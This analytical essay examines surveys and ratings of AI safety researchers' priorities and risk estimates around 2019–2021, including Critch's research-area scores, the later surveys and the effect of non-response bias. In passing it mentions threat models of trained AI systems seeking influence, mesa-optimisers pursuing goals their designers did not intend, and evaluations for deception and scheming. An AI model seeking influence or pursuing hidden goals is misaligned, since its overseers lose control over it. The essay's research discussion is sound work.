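One respondent wasn't sure the question about research covered all of agent foundations. They answered 60%, but said the number might rise if "technical" research included philosophy, such as decision theory.

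Another forum poll from the period, *Which variables are most strategically relevant?*, ran before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the general public. People suggested facts about the future that would matter for how AI goes, such as whether everyone would have access to the most powerful systems, and voted for the ones they thought most important. The result was a ranking of uncertainties, and someone could vote for every item without favouring any research agenda.

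Clarke described AI safety as groups pursuing quite different agendas, with few written arguments for why each group prioritized its own. In a forum thread about the AI safety community's mistakes, Clarke named Christiano's case for prosaic alignment as a notable exception. A published argument doesn't show how many people agreed with it.

### Critch's ten scores

Critch rated research areas, which he defined as topics that groups of people already worked and published on. Most of the ten areas were academic fields that had developed largely outside the alignment community. Iterated amplification, Christiano's main agenda, was not on the list.

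Each area got a score out of ten on three scales, which Critch called "entirely subjective":

- **Helpfulness** is how much new research in the area would reduce existential risk, given how people are likely to use it. Harmful uses lower the score.
- **Educational value** is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would gain from learning about the area or working in it.
- **Neglect** is how far technical progress falls short of what the world needs. Critch scored it for 2015 and 2020 and predicted it for 2030. A fashionable topic can still be neglected on this scale if little has come of the attention.

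| Area | What it is about | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Accountability | Making AI systems, and the companies behind them, answerable | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
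| Human–robot interaction | Machines that work with real people | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness | Treating different people and groups justly | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems to interact | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
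| Preference learning | Learning what a person wants | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |

The helpfulness scores depend on Critch's theory of how technical research reduces existential risk. Critch expected governments and the public to make demands of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years, for instance that AI be fair or not lead to human extinction. A company can dismiss such a demand as impossible if the necessary techniques are ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a method that works. Critch therefore thought the most useful thing a computer scientist could do was anticipate these demands and start solving the technical problems behind them.

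Critch gave preference learning 1/10 on this theory because companies already wanted products that understand their customers, so the work would happen anyway. The area includes the 2017 research by Christiano and others on learning from human feedback. Critch gave interpretability 8/10, partly because it helps developers judge their own systems. He also hoped that rival companies and countries would cooperate more easily if they could inspect each other's AI.

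The 3/10 for agent foundations is an average of very different possibilities. Critch thought the research could be extremely helpful if people applied it to fairness or accountability, but that a better theory of decisions might also help advertisers manipulate the public. The forum user Raemon, reviewing the post a year later, pointed out that readers can't tell from the table whether an area is useless or could do both a lot of good and a lot of harm.

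Agent foundations also has the highest educational value in the table. Critch's reason was that society will contain an enormous number of AI decisions, so people need to understand the basic unit very well. Suppose that people carry out some AI-related operation a million times, and that any one of these could end in catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that none of them will, they have to be about 99.99994% sure of each:

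0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

Critch advised researchers worried about extinction to learn about agent foundations, but doubted that any given new result in the field would help much. A poll with a single question about how "promising" the area was would have missed this distinction.

### What other researchers objected to

Critch's low scores for the areas closest to alignment drew the most criticism. About half of Critch's motivation for the post was a worry that alignment research mostly considers one person and one AI system, while the real world will have many of both. Critch called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety".

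Critch listed two uses for alignment research. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI globally, or as a way to build powerful AI that makes the world safer, though Critch thought the second use came close to a plan for taking over the world. Christiano replied that there was a simple, direct case for alignment research. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people, and this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. Daniel Filan, another commenter, agreed with Christiano that Critch's list left out the main use, which is to let people build powerful systems that behave as planned.

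Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. If a company releases a product as soon as it reaches a certain level of reliability, research on reliability brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. A company that requires a certain level of combined quality would then use better reliability research to release a product that is more reliable and perhaps a little slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that ignoring everything else was roughly correct.

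Neither Critch nor Christiano offered evidence about actual companies. Robustness research deserves about 1/10 under Critch's assumption and could deserve a good deal more under Christiano's.

Two other objections were that Critch's own theory supported different scores. A commenter called Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques would strengthen public demand that companies not sell AI that does things literally nobody wants. Shah similarly argued that most public demands will be for some vague property, such as fairness, that nobody can write down as a formula. A natural way to meet such a demand is to collect examples of behaviour that does and doesn't have the property, train the system on them, and then check that it keeps the property in unfamiliar situations. The training step is very close to preference learning and the checking step is robustness, the two areas Critch had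 ranked lowest.

Shah expected this to work within a decade for demands such as getting language systems to almost never deceive people into thinking the systems are human. He did agree with Critch about some of the work. Critch had cited six papers as good examples of preference learning, and Shah thought four of them clearly helped with the problem he cared about. Shah was less excited about one of the other two, which he had co-written.

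Critch didn't answer Nisan or Shah in the thread, but did reply when Christiano asked why aligning each AI with its user wouldn't be enough. Christiano had pointed out that companies and governments could use aligned AI too, and that AI systems representing different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. Critch answered that giving everyone a powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could speed up its destruction. Critch argued that an AI also has to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair, or people will fight over what it is doing. Critch thought this was necessary to get existential risk below about 3%.

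Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, considered what would settle the argument. If nobody can align even a single AI, the future contains almost nothing of value. If people can do that but can't align AI with society as a whole, a small group may seize absolute power. Which problem deserves more work depends on which one people would solve anyway, how hard each is, and whether one must come first. Kosoy was not convinced that Critch had shown that the social problem should take priority. Critch responded with an essay of stories in which individual AI systems do their jobs and humanity still dies out.

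Koen Holtman adopted Critch's principle of preparing for public demands, and used it to lower the ratings of interpretability, fairness and accountability. Holtman had worked for a medical equipment company, where regulators required extensive records of development and testing, audited them, and could keep a product off the market. Regulators could treat other AI companies the same way without new research. Holtman would have given a higher priority to corrigibility, research on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, which Critch hadn't rated.

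### A table with a single respondent

Critch's scores are one person's opinions, and some were probably unusual. Christiano called many of the views behind them "locally-contrarian", meaning out of line with the rest of the community, and suspected that they came from unusual estimates of the size of different risks. Shah reached a similar conclusion in his newsletter. He thought he and Critch might agree about how strongly companies were motivated to align their products, but he was far more optimistic about how well society would govern them. Another commenter guessed that Critch would score research on a single AI and a single user higher if he came to expect a sudden jump in AI progress.

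Critch was also trying to change people's priorities. He wouldn't have needed to argue that the field concentrates too much on alignment if its members already agreed, so the typical reader of the post in 2020 would probably have given preference learning more than 1/10, though we can't tell from the post how much more. Raemon hoped that Christiano and Yudkowsky would write similar posts and expected them to start from radically different premises.

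The table shows that a well-informed researcher could doubt the value of both prosaic alignment and agent foundations. A poll that offered only those two options would have given Critch no good option to choose.

### AE Studio asks directly

In 2024 AE Studio asked alignment researchers to rate a range of research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising", and then to predict how the rest of the community would rate them. Nobody seems to have done this in 2020. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 125 researchers took part. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through forum posts and gave $40 to charity for each person with current grant funding for alignment work.

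The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and "evals", which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. They were next most enthusiastic about what AE Studio called prosaic approaches, such as eliminating deception or adjusting a trained model. They were less excited about getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and least excited about theoretical work, including attempts to design provably safe systems.

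They also predicted this ranking accurately, whereas the optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019 had only a vague idea of what their colleagues believed and why.

Although the respondents were enthusiastic about evals and interpretability, they generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before somebody built AGI, and that existing agendas didn't cover the plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspected that evals and interpretability were popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. That is possible, but AE Studio had a stake in the question, since most of its own projects would fall into the unpopular theory category. Another possible explanation is that researchers had learned more from these methods than from theory.

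These results are not a record of opinion in 2019. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Most had therefore joined the field well after GPT-3 and couldn't report from memory what researchers thought before they arrived.

The categories had also changed. AE Studio listed interpretability and evals separately from "prosaic" approaches, but much of the work in all three is prosaic by Christiano's definition, because it deals with AI built by roughly current methods. The results could therefore be used to argue that prosaic alignment had won, by adding the three categories together, or that it came second, by quoting AE Studio's ranking as it stands.

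### 105 topics and 53 experts

O'Brien and colleagues ran a more detailed survey between December 2024 and March 2025. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published on those topics. Only 53 (10%) rated any of them. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their own expertise and then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each topic:

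- Importance: solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They multiplied instead of adding because they thought a topic had to do well on both to deserve priority. The table gives their five highest-scoring topics, and iterated amplification for comparison, with the number of people who rated each topic in brackets.

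| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
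| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | about 12.9 |

The top topic ranked first for importance based on ratings from only three people, who all gave it the maximum score of 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score 18.4, and it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left another 29 topics out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. They advise readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. The general preference for testing and monitoring is more believable than the order of any two topics, because nine of the top fifteen topics are in those areas and the preference matches what AE Studio found.

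Respondents were also rating their own specialities. All but one of the 53 considered at least one topic both important and tractable, as one would expect of researchers who chose to work on these topics.

This survey's results are even harder to apply to 2019 than AE Studio's. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their list with language models in mind, and nobody before GPT-3 could have had a considered opinion about monitoring agents built on them. Their threshold for severe harm is far below an existential catastrophe. The limit of two years and $10 million also disadvantages any agenda that needs decades of basic research, as agent foundations might.

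Iterated amplification appears on the list, but its score can't be compared over time because no earlier scores exist. The score also combines a fairly high rating for importance with a mediocre one for what $10 million would achieve, and researchers in 2019 might have agreed about the approach's importance but disagreed about its prospects, or the reverse. The low scores for "theory" don't allow a comparison either, because O'Brien and colleagues used that word mostly for the mathematics of how neural networks learn, which has little to do with MIRI's work on idealised agents.

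People who write such questions still struggle to make them clear. In 2026 a group called CaML asked a panel of 15 researchers, and then forum readers, how strongly they agreed with statements about alignment, including some about where the next dollar would do the most good. In the comments on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, one reader said that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) instead interviewed people about what the field should do, partly because some of the interviewees' ideas were too vague or intuitive for a survey.

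### How often do experts agree about what is promising?

A 2026 experiment suggests that individual safety researchers often disagree about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research proposals by comparing their judgments with those of human researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, based on questions that had motivated real projects. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each. After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

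Baig and colleagues measured how often two researchers who hadn't been in the same discussion preferred the same proposal from a pair. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve this. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

The final test used 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues put human agreement on these pairs at 77%. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Baig and colleagues had selected the pairs because people were likely to agree about them, so 53% is a better guide than either figure to how researchers judge an ordinary pair of proposals. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, and some from differences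 of opinion about whether a technique would work.

This is compatible with the orderly ranking in AE Studio's survey. Suppose that 60% of researchers prefer interpretability to theory and 40% prefer theory. A large survey will usually put interpretability first, and respondents may well predict that it will. But two researchers chosen at random will agree only slightly more than half the time:

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

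Even if a clear ranking of agendas from 2020 existed, any two people in the field could still have been about as likely to disagree as to agree.

The comparison between proposals and agendas is loose. Researchers in the experiment had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round, whereas people in the field have spent years thinking about the main agendas. One AI system wrote all the proposals, and all were for experiments, so they may have been more alike than prosaic alignment and agent foundations are. Researchers might therefore agree more about agendas than about proposals. They might also agree less, because choosing between agendas depends on how AI will develop over decades, which Christiano and MIRI had argued about for years without either side persuading the other.

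## How far can such small samples speak for the field?

The August 2020 survey had 75 respondents and the May 2021 survey had 44. The people who didn't reply or weren't asked are a bigger obstacle to generalizing about the field than the small sample sizes.

### How much could chance explain?

In May 2021, 11 of the 19 researchers that Bensinger counted (58%) put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. Suppose those 19 were a random sample from a much larger group. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the group's true share might be from 58%. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of random samples. The Wilson interval is a version that works fairly well for small samples. For a share p among n people, with z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of:

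(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.579 and n = 19, the interval is (0.680 ± 0.244) / 1.202, or about 36% to 77%. So the true share could be a clear minority or a large majority, though the interval narrowly excludes the 80% that Bensinger had predicted.

The formula assumes that the 19 respondents were chosen at random, so that only chance makes the sample differ from the group. But both teams invited everyone on a list, and the recipients decided whether to answer. If worried people are more likely to answer, more respondents won't fix the error. With 1,900 respondents and the same 58%, the interval would shrink to about 56% to 60%, but the true figure for the group could still lie outside it.

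The formula can also exaggerate the effect of chance, because it is meant for groups far larger than the sample. At least 22 of the 44 respondents in May put the first risk at 20% or more, and the usual Wilson interval for 22 out of 44 is 36% to 64%. But only about 117 people received the survey. If they are the whole group of interest and the 44 are a random sample of them, only about 73 people's answers are unknown. Correcting for this narrows the interval to roughly 39% to 61%.

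### The people who didn't answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. One way to see how bad it could be is to fill in the missing answers in the most extreme ways possible. For the share of May recipients who put the first risk at 20% or more, the extremes are:

- If all 73 non-respondents would have answered below 20%, the share is 22/117, or 19%.
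- If all 73 would have answered 20% or more, the share is (22 + 73)/117, or 81%.

(The 22 is a minimum because several people answered exactly 20%. Each extra person would raise both figures by just under a percentage point.)

The same reasoning applies to the 69% of August respondents who had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives the percentage but not the number of people who answered that question. If all 75 did, then 52 had lowered their estimate, and the share among the 135 people on the list lies between 39% and 83%. But respondents evidently skipped some questions, since 32 didn't name an employer. If only 58 people answered this one, 69% would mean 40 people, and the range would widen to 30% to 87%. The survey team had a fuller version of the results that could show how many answered, but published only the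 short version.

These are worst cases, and the truth is unlikely to be near either end. The May share would be 19% only if every worried recipient replied and all 73 people who didn't reply were less worried. But people also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to how worried they are, such as being on holiday.

A commenter under AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey took a more realistic approach by asking how much likelier one side was to reply. If people with estimates of 20% or above were twice as likely as the rest to answer in May, an even split among respondents would mean that the full group had twice as many people below 20% as above it, so the true share at 20% or above would be a third.

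| Assumption about who replied | May 2021: risk of 20% or more | August 2020: had lowered their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally likely | 50% | 69% |
| One side 1.5 times as likely | 40–60% | 60–77% |
| One side twice as likely | 33–67% | 53–82% |
| No assumption | 19–81% | 39–83% |

The August column is calculated as if all 75 people answered, 52 of whom had lowered their estimate and 23 of whom had not. On those numbers, most people on the list had lowered their estimate, unless those who had were more than 2.26 times as likely to reply as those who had not (52 divided by 23). The May result is more fragile, because a small difference in response rates would mean that the half it reports was a minority of the list.

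Bensinger checked how often MIRI staff had replied, and also compared response rates by when people received the survey. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives a response rate of about 30% for those who got it on 3–4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15–17 May, counting only respondents who named an employer. People who had three weeks to reply were about as likely to do so as people who had ten days, so a longer deadline probably wouldn't have raised the response rate much.

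Neither check compares the opinions of respondents and non-respondents. These may have differed, because everyone who opened the May survey could see its title, "Existential risk from AI". People who found the topic overblown, or who were tired of arguing about it, could have closed the survey at once.

The best remedy would have been to pick some of the non-respondents at random and pester them. Suppose Bensinger had chosen 20 of the 73, got a one-line answer from each, and found that 10 put the first risk at 20% or more. The Wilson formula would then be appropriate, because these 20 really are a random sample, and it gives 30% to 70% for the non-respondents. Combining this with the 22 people who had already answered gives:

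(22 + 0.3 × 73) / 117 ≈ 38%

(22 + 0.7 × 73) / 117 ≈ 62%

Twenty short emails would have cut the width of the range from 62 percentage points to about 25.

### Who got onto the list

Who was included in the sampling frame, the list of people who receive a survey, depended partly on personal connections. The organisers chose the organisations, and people at those organisations often chose the individuals. Clarke and colleagues found their independent researchers through recommendations from the groups they had contacted. FHI's representative in May thought that five to eight of the people he had included might not consider themselves part of the target group, or that Bensinger might not want to count them.

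Both lists also consisted largely of people who had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, and that raises the estimates even if everyone replies honestly. Imagine that 1,000 people study the arguments. Eight hundred decide that the risk is 1% and 200 decide that it is 30%, so the average is 6.8%. One in a hundred of the first group goes to work on AI safety, compared with one in five of the second. The field then has 8 sceptics and 40 worried people, and a perfect survey of it finds an average of:

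(8 × 1 + 40 × 30) / 48 ≈ 25%

Surveys show large differences between groups. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40 on whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. So a list of safety researchers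 may also contain unusually many people who expect current methods to produce AGI.

The gap is large, but it comes from very few people's answers. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven of them. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also belonged to.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety, and concluded that researchers should explain those ideas better. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people who find the danger implausible don't read about it. Such selection means that the average view of the worried experts can't be taken as the judgement of everyone who has looked at the arguments, though it doesn't show that the worried experts are wrong, since they have usually thought about the question for longer.

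The choice of organisations would also have largely decided the result of any question about research agendas. In an exaggerated case where everyone at MIRI backed agent foundations and everyone elsewhere backed prosaic alignment, support for agent foundations among people who named an employer would have been 2% in August 2020 and 19% in May 2021, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Some researchers were missing. Neither survey contains an identifiable view from DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories, even though Bensinger's was sent there. Academics outside the network had little chance of taking part. For example, Critch had credited groups at Duke and Cornell with some of the progress in agent foundations, but neither university was on either list. The lists also left out people who had studied the case for AI risk, found it weak and moved on to other work.

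Both lists are well suited to a narrower question. If the question is what people researching long-term AI topics at Bensinger's chosen organisations thought, the 117 recipients are close to the whole population, and adding a few hundred professors would only have made the answer less clear. For that question, non-response is a bigger problem than the choice of recipients.

The results become misleading when a writer leaves out the organisations' names and calls the respondents "experts", which Shah had warned readers not to do with the May results. The respondents worked on AI risk, but they had no proven skill at forecasting. When the August results came out, Shah's newsletter summary, posted under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, treated the disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen as another reason not to take the May numbers too seriously. The August team also told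 readers to take its own results "with a grain of salt".

### Would a much bigger survey do better?

AI Impacts ran far larger surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though it hadn't published the 2024 results by the end of October 2025. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses. The response rate was about 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, compared with 56% and 38% for the two alignment surveys.

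Chance adds little error in a survey this large. A question that all 2,778 respondents answered would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. But in the worst case, non-response could distort the results much more than in the small surveys. Around 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If 15% of the people contacted replied, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

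Critics have focused on the 85% who didn't respond. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined because many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates are too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard, which could push the results either way. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

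Another researcher, Tim van Erven, did take part and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without giving any mechanism. His objection concerns what the answers mean, so a higher response rate wouldn't address it.

AI Impacts replied in detail to the charge of bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction didn't appear until the third page. 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety researchers. The median probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5% both for respondents who had given the subject little or no thought and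 for everyone else.

This is strong evidence that the 5% median didn't come from a group of very worried respondents. Removing the most worried 10.3% would move the median to the answer originally at about the 45th percentile, which was still 5% by AI Impacts' figures. It is weaker evidence about missing sceptics, because the replies don't show what Dietterich would have written. AI Impacts has a little information on non-respondents, because in 2024 it gave them a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned worries about what such research would lead to.

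In the forum thread under AI Impacts' announcement, one reader noted that some medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and suggested paying fewer people more money. AI Impacts answered that it had tried offering $100 the year before and that this had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The commenter who proposed comparing response rates thought it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, which would cut the 40% to about 20%. Response rates differed by at most about 1.5 times between groups such as academics and industry researchers. A similar difference between worried and unworried researchers would put the true figure at roughly 30% or 50%, depending on which group replied more often. By October 2025 the survey had passed peer review, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most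 groups responded at similar rates.

A rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), got results that look completely different. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while malicious use, other misuse and misinformation each got about 9–11%. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future.

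Their response rate is even lower. They report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts reports 4%, counting only the responses in the final analysis. But the two surveys could differ even without bias, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are already happening. If all 99,516 people had replied to both surveys, the 3% and the 5% could both have been correct.

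## What do the surveys reveal about the standing of prosaic alignment before GPT-3?

Neither survey asked about prosaic alignment, so the surveys would not have measured support for it even if everybody on both lists had replied. Anyone using them to estimate that support has to infer the kind of AI researchers expected from the catastrophes they found plausible, infer from that the research they favoured, and then project those views back from August 2020 or May 2021 to the months before GPT-3.

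Most people who received either survey worked outside MIRI, the main home of agent foundations. Two of the five scenarios in the August survey, the two parts of Christiano's essay, describe failures of trained systems. Among the August respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for a takeover by a single superintelligence. These facts might suggest that the field had already moved on from MIRI's ideas to work on machine learning.

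### Working outside MIRI

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that 17 of the roughly 117 people who received the May survey worked at MIRI. In August, Clarke and colleagues named twelve organisations, including MIRI.

But researchers who don't work on agent foundations don't necessarily work on prosaic alignment. Someone at a policy institute could have a considered view about war and no opinion on how to align a neural network. In May, 16 of the 44 respondents said they had not done a lot of technical safety research. Technical researchers outside MIRI didn't all favour prosaic work either. Critch had scored preference learning even lower than agent foundations for its effect on existential risk.

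MIRI's share also depended on which organisations the survey teams chose to invite.

### Expecting a certain kind of failure

The scenarios are better evidence, since they at least concern AI. A respondent who gave 40% to the influence-seeking scenario in Part 2 of Christiano's essay presumably expected powerful AI to come from some kind of training.

This respondent could still have taken either side on prosaic alignment. If training easily produces influence-seeking systems, that is a reason to study training closely and learn to catch such systems early, but also to think that nobody can safely build AI this way without understanding intelligence much better. In a 2021 forum discussion, a commenter who thought prosaic alignment was doomed said a main reason was that machine learning produces such opaque models. That person could have given Part 2 a very high probability.

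Choosing the "Superintelligence" scenario also doesn't show which camp a respondent belonged to. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes the scenario without mentioning how the system was built, so a prosaic researcher who expected a sudden jump in the abilities of neural networks could have chosen it.

The list of scenarios may be more informative than the probabilities. Clarke and colleagues chose scenarios that were already prominent in discussions, and Christiano's essay had appeared only in 2019. The other three scenarios also had written descriptions from before GPT-3. Most of the discussion probably happened before the GPT-3 paper, which came out only three months before the survey. So Christiano's account of how AI could go wrong had become prominent by early 2020, at least among the people Clarke and colleagues read and talked to, though his account of how to prevent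 it may have been less popular.

### Could GPT-3 have caused the shift?

Despite the survey's dates, the share who had lowered their estimate was probably already above half before GPT-3. If all 75 respondents answered that question, 69% is about 52 people, and at least 15 of them would have had to lower their estimate only after GPT-3 for the earlier share to fall below half. That is possible, but three months is a short time for so many people to change their minds, and GPT-3 gave them no obvious reason to think a sudden takeover less likely. It might even have made some of them more worried about one.

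Most of the shift probably happened before GPT-3. But it was a shift between threat models, and the arrival of new scenarios may explain some of it.

The main survey results do not show whether most alignment researchers already backed prosaic work by early 2020, or whether most were undecided or sceptical until GPT-3 and came round soon afterwards.

| Result | If prosaic work was already established | If it took off after GPT-3 |
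|---|---|---|
| August 2020: Christiano's scenarios got about as much probability as "Superintelligence" | Researchers had absorbed his view of AI, including his view of how to align it | Researchers had absorbed his warnings but not his remedy |
| August 2020: 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" | They had come to expect gradual progress, with time to test fixes | They had more scenarios to choose from |
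| May 2021: people outside MIRI gave much lower estimates of risk than people at MIRI | They had long thought that people could align systems like the existing ones | They had spent a year with a system that made alignment look more manageable |

Bayes' rule shows how little such results should move anyone. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that the two histories are equally likely. They guess that a majority would report a lower estimate for "Superintelligence" with 70% probability in the first history and 60% in the second. After seeing the result, they should give the first history a probability of:

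(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 54%

The 70% and 60% are invented, and someone else might choose figures further apart. But to reach 75%, they would have to think the result three times as likely in one history as in the other, and there is no obvious reason it would be.

The May result is a little more useful because it shows that, a year after GPT-3, most researchers outside MIRI who named an employer did not share MIRI's pessimism. If MIRI's outlook had still dominated the field in early 2020, many people would have had to become much more optimistic within a year, and at least two respondents were repeating estimates that were already a year or more old. But people can be optimistic for reasons unrelated to prosaic alignment. In 2019, Gleave's biggest reason was doubt about the case for catastrophe.

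### A map of the field from January 2020

GPT-3 could not have influenced records written before it. Shah's review of alignment research from 2019 and part of 2018 came out in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The review is much broader than the five interviews that Bergal summarised, as Shah selected from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300.

Much of what he described was prosaic or close to it. Researchers were trying to get AI systems to learn what people value, behave well in unfamiliar situations and avoid unnecessary side effects. Others wanted to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One proposal for this was iterated amplification. Another was debate, in which an AI argues against a copy of itself and a human judges who won. Its proponents hope that each side will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can evaluate arguments they couldn't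 have come up with.

The review also covered the kind of theory associated with MIRI. One problem was how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because standard theory treats the agent as separate from that world, like a person playing a video game. Another was how to define optimisation, because an attempt at a precise definition can count a bottle cap as an optimiser that keeps water in the bottle.

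Some topics belonged to both agent foundations and prosaic alignment. Researchers had become interested in "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, perhaps a different goal from the one its designers had in mind. This is both a theoretical question about agents and a question about what can go wrong in training neural networks. A poll that forced people working on it to choose between the two traditions would have misclassified many of them.

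The review can't be used to calculate what share of research was prosaic. Shah warned that the order of topics had nothing to do with their importance. He gave decision theory a single sentence in his summary, and barely covered interpretability or research on inputs designed to fool a model, because he hadn't followed those areas closely. He also mostly left out papers whose main achievement was a better score on some measure. These omissions probably excluded more prosaic work than theory.

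Shah was himself one of the optimists that AI Impacts had interviewed, but his review doesn't describe a field that had come to share his views. He noted that two posts arguing forcefully for gradual progress in AI had received little response even though many researchers disagreed with them.

One reader of the review was surprised by how little attention alignment researchers had paid to supervised learning, in which people train a system on examples labelled with the right answers. This was by far the most common way of teaching existing systems what people want. The reader suggested persuading DeepMind and OpenAI to move resources from reinforcement learning to systems that learn from fewer examples. So even alignment researchers who worked on machine learning could pay little attention to the methods that most of the profession used.

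In his newsletter at the end of 2020, seven months after GPT-3, Rohin Shah said he didn't expect to write another review, partly because the old one was still quite a good overview of the discussion. Shah worked at DeepMind by then. If GPT-3 had quickly turned a field of theorists into a field of machine-learning researchers, he would presumably have wanted a new overview. But he also called a much longer annual review by another writer a "stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter missed.

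### Counting papers

A bibliography could in principle measure what researchers worked on without asking them. For the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to list all the formal research that safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016, and found about 360 items. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale.

The largest contributors of technical papers were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries were papers that had been available as drafts for several years. The database covers only published work, so it can't show how much agent foundations research people were doing or confirm that most technical work happened outside MIRI.

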